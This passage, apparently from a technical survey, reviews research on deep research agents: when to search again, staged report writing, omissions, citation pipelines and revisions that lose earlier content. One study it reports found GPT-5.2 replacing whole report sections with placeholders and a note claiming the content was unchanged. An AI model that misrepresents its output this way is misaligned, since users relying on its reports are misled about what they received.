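Li and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide when to search again. It uses six features of the first attempt, such as the length of the answer and how far the best search result stands out from the others, and it needs no model call. Compared with always searching again, this approach used 39% to 57% of the tokens and scored about 2.6 points lower on average. The loss was larger for one Mistral model on the hardest set of questions, where the score was 30.6 instead of 39.7.

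More calls can help a great deal if they find better evidence. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a system that could search and open documents repeatedly used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search. Recall for the top-ranked result rose from 8.4% to 49.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though recall doesn't measure whether the model used the evidence it found. Repeated searching does not always find more. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026), a model allowed to decide whether to search again did so 10% of the time, and 53% of the documents it got back were the same as before. A fixed step that reranked the first results worked better.

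Extra model calls can have benefits other than accuracy. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-stage system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, with separate calls for planning, drafting, selecting, writing and checking. It made at least 3.4 times as many model calls as simpler versions. Its answers were more complete than those of a basic retrieval system, by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, but not reliably more correct. Two versions without the planning, selection and checking stages gained about as much in completeness. But the full system saves each stage's input and output, so a policy researcher can trace a wrong figure to the stage that introduced it.

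## Separating research from writing in long reports

A short answer to the PayPal question is wrong if it doesn't name Lores. But a report on PayPal's strategy makes dozens of claims from many pages, and it can leave out the change of chief executive without containing a false sentence. Checking each sentence against its source would not reveal the omission. Even in answers based on only five documents, Zhao and colleagues counted more omissions than any other type of failure.

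A deep research agent searches the web for evidence and writes a long, cited report. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main difficulty for these agents is reconciling and organizing many sources, rather than finding a rare fact.

### Facts that never reach the report

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured omission by scoring an agent's retrieved material and its final report against the same hidden checklist. The researchers built the checklists from links between Wikipedia articles. For a report on the origins of roguelike video games, one checklist item is that *Rogue* became popular partly because a version of Unix included it.

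Seven models researched 24 topics in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Their reports did not fully cover 47.0% of the items that the retrieved material fully covered. Depending on the model, the reports kept 66% to 90% of the items closest to the topic, but 16% to 46% of those three links away.

Some of these omissions are good editing, since a report can't include everything and the agents never saw the checklist. But search doesn't account for all the differences between models. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved about as much relevant material as Qwen3.8 Max, yet kept 36.4% of the items while Qwen3.8 Max kept 65.6%. Its reports were also much shorter. When the researchers asked for 1,200 words, both models wrote close to that length, and the gap in their overall scores shrank only from 13.3 points to 9.9. *LifeSearch* (2026) also found that longer reports tend to score higher, with clear exceptions.

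### Writing in one turn and in stages

*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes search from the test by supplying the sources. Each of its 96 tasks starts from a published survey paper, usually in computer science. The model receives material from the papers that the survey cites and must write its own survey of the same subject.

The researchers turned each original survey into about 200 checklist items. Roughly two thirds cover content, such as a method that a good survey should mention. The rest cover organization that the prompt explicitly requests, such as the entries in a table. A judge model gives each item 1 point if the report covers it correctly, 0 if the report omits it and −1 if the report gets it wrong. For a group of items with total S and a threshold θ,

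score = min(1, S / θ)

The threshold lets a report earn full marks without mentioning everything. Suppose a group lists ten methods and the threshold is eight. A report that describes six correctly and omits four scores 75%. If it describes two of those four incorrectly, it scores 50%.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of writing:

- **Single turn.** The model reads a summary of every cited paper and writes the whole survey in one generation.
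- **Staged.** The model plans the sections from the same summaries. For each section, it picks the most relevant papers, takes notes on their full text and writes. A final call polishes the combined draft.

The table gives percentages. Precision is the share of mentioned items that the report got right.

| Model | Overall, single turn | Overall, staged | Organization, single turn | Organization, staged | Precision, single turn | Precision, staged |
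|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 16.0 | 69.5 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.8 | 35.5 | 23.3 | 27.5 | 79.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 79.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 26.2 | 85.5 | 95.3 |

The original surveys scored 96.1% overall, so a faulty judge does not explain the low scores. When writing the report in a single turn, the weaker models described the field in general terms and left out many of the specific points in the summaries. Qwen3-30B omitted most of the checklist. When the prompt asked for particular categories or attributes, the weaker models left some out and filled others with unsupported statements.

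Staged writing raised every model's overall score by 5 to 11 points. But the staged workflow also gave the model the full text of selected papers, while the single-turn workflow gave it only summaries, so the gain reflects both better evidence and the division of work. Staging improved adherence to structural constraints only for the two Qwen models, although the abstract claims the improvement more broadly.

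The last stage, polishing, also damaged reports. GPT-5.2 often replaced whole sections with placeholders and a note that the content had not changed from the draft. The researchers excluded 37 of its 96 reports for this reason. The other 59 averaged 37.0% overall, but the study gives no single-turn score for the same tasks.

### A fact-checking pipeline in five stages

Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, describe a system that receives a claim, a verdict and about eight source articles, and writes an article explaining the verdict. It works in five stages:

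1. **Evidence set.** A program splits the sources into overlapping two-sentence passages, ranks them by relevance to the claim and keeps ten, with at most two from any source.
2. **Plan.** A language model lists three to six supporting points with word-for-word quotes and web addresses. If the evidence conflicts with the verdict, the model has to record the conflict.
3. **Draft.** The same model writes 250 to 450 words from the plan, with a citation after every factual sentence.
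4. **Gated revision.** The model revises the draft only if it has fewer than three citations, cites fewer than two sources, or contains a substantial factual sentence without a citation. The program discards a revision that is too short, too long or has lost all its citations.
5. **Citation audit.** The program deletes citations to addresses outside the supplied sources. A small model that judges whether one text supports another then helps it add missing citations and remove redundant ones.

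The table compares the system with the competition's baseline on 1,158 claims. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | SourceMinds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 0.337 | 0.223 |
| Citation recall | 0.339 | 0.240 |
| Share of sources cited | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Agreement with the reference article | 0.245 | 0.298 |

Citation recall of 0.339 means that, by the automatic measure, the cited sources fully supported only about a third of the cited sentences. A draft full of wrong citations could pass both the gate and the audit, because the gate counts citations without checking whether they support anything, and the audit has no step that removes a sentence's only citation when the source does not support the sentence.

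Hasan and colleagues attribute the low agreement with the reference articles to weak reasoning from the evidence to the verdict. Length probably contributes too, because the reference articles average 2,105 words and an article of at most 450 words has to omit much of their content.

The study reports no test with a stage removed, so the improvement in citations could come from the writing prompt, the audit or both. *Mind2Report* (2026) tested a staged report writer with parts removed. The system handled time-sensitive information worse without its store of collected evidence, and its reports were the shortest and least consistent when it did not write step by step.

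Dividing the work also creates more points at which facts and citations can get lost. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's output in three deep research systems against that agent's input. Agents that summarized one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences, while agents that wrote research notes from those summaries made mistakes in 46.6% to 70.8%. The mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as unsupported statements. They were labeled automatically, and the labels exactly matched human ones for 76% of sentences.

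In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the last stage, where one agent assembles the text. Hirsch and colleagues told this agent not to use uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of the research notes. These two fixes raised citation recall by about 5 points without lowering report quality. Passing on the original wording also preserves facts that general summaries can omit.

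### What agents lose when they revise

A user who spots an omission can ask the agent to add the missing material. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested this with five deep research agents. A model playing the user asked each agent either to fix one gap in the content or to change the format. The researchers then measured how often the agent followed the request, and how many of the checklist items covered in the first report were covered less fully or not at all in the revision. The table gives percentages.

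| Agent | Content request followed | Earlier items lost | Format request followed | Earlier items lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | 98.5 | 14.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6 | 34.3 | 85.5 | 27.8 |
| LangChain | 93.0 | 38.6 | 91.1 | 23.9 |
| Tongyi | 90.2 | 31.5 | 94.3 | 23.2 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 94.9 | 14.0 |

The agents nearly always did what the user asked, but lost an average of 31% of the earlier items after a content request and 21% after a format request. When a user asked only for more varied sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir, the revision dropped the passage on the company's expansion beyond government work.

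After a content request, the share of cited claims supported by their sources also fell, by 4 to 27 points depending on the agent and the question set. When Perplexity's agent was prompted only to reflect and revise, 68% of its new reports had no citations. Agents also undid earlier corrections. By the fourth version, Perplexity's reports satisfied only 66% of all requests made so far.

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the LangChain system with three models on 50 tasks. The system repeats its research and rewrites the whole report each time. They gave it feedback on two or three weaknesses in the research, such as relying on annual totals where the task needed quarterly filings.

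In the table, scores run from 0 to 100 and the other figures are percentages. The last column shows the share of the second report's cited addresses that reappear in the third.

| Model | First report | Second | Third | Criteria lost in second | Criteria lost in third | Citations kept in third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 56.2 | 51.2 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
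| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 54.0 |

The first rewrite helped all three models, but the second lowered GPT-4.1's score. GPT-4.1's second rewrite met 219 new criteria but no longer met 281 that its previous report had met. It kept 1.8% of the previous report's five-word sequences, while DeepSeek kept 26.7%. Keeping more of the text may preserve what a report already covers, but three models are too few to establish this, and DeepSeek also wrote the best first reports.

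The two studies seem to disagree about whether a first revision helps. Chen and colleagues found that one content request usually lowered a report's overall coverage, while Sabharwal and colleagues found gains of 8 to 15 points. The LangChain system lost 38.6% of earlier items in the first study, where it ran mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, but only 14.5% in the second, where it ran on the same model. This difference is partly because Chen and colleagues also counted partial losses.

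The breadth of the feedback probably matters too. Chen and colleagues found that requesting several missing items at once raised coverage and reduced losses, so users may get better results by collecting their requests and asking for one revision. In both studies, though, the feedback came from the same checklist used to grade the result, and ordinary users would not know so precisely what was missing.

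### Editing or rewriting

When a model rewrites a report, it has to produce every correct claim and citation again, and it may lose or change any of them. Chen and colleagues tried two ways to make revisions more local. Either a model turned the user's request into a detailed edit plan, or a separate model made the revision. For OpenAI's agent, the edit plan cut the items lost after a content request from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the separate model cut them to 10.7%. But citation support fell by 26.3 points with the edit plan and 30.4 points with the separate model, compared with 22.2 points with neither. In both cases the model still had to write out the whole report, so it could still change text outside the request.

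A program can restrict a model to local edits. In *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), the program numbers every sentence of a draft medical report. The model returns only a list of edits, each of which replaces a numbered sentence or inserts a new one after it. The model also names the supporting evidence for each edit. The program then applies the edits and leaves every other sentence unchanged.

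Local edits can leave a report inconsistent. RARR, for example, corrected a number but kept the conclusion drawn from it. The medical editor's instructions address this by requiring the model to correct a contradiction wherever it appears and to remove details that depend on a finding the evidence rules out, but the model still has to notice those details.

*Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) compared editing a report section by section with writing a new one from scratch. The editing system keeps the evidence behind each section, checks whether the source pages have changed, and updates the affected sections. For yearly updates with open-weight models, editing scored 49.1 for quality and writing a new report scored 48.8. Editing also used 22% fewer tokens and fewer than half as many searches, and it preserved far more of the existing text.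 But when the two versions were ten years apart, editing used 45% more tokens than writing a new report and scored slightly lower.

The quality score covered comprehensiveness, insight, readability and whether the report followed the request. It did not count outdated statements left in after an update, which are the main danger of local editing. For example, an editor could replace Chriss with Lores in a report's section on management but leave a later paragraph about Chriss's plans for the coming year.

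Local editing therefore suits updates that affect a few identifiable claims, as long as the system also searches the rest of the report for statements that depend on them. A rewrite makes more sense when much of the content or structure is out of date. A program can then flag any claims and citations from the old version that are missing from the new one, so that an editor can decide which omissions were intended.
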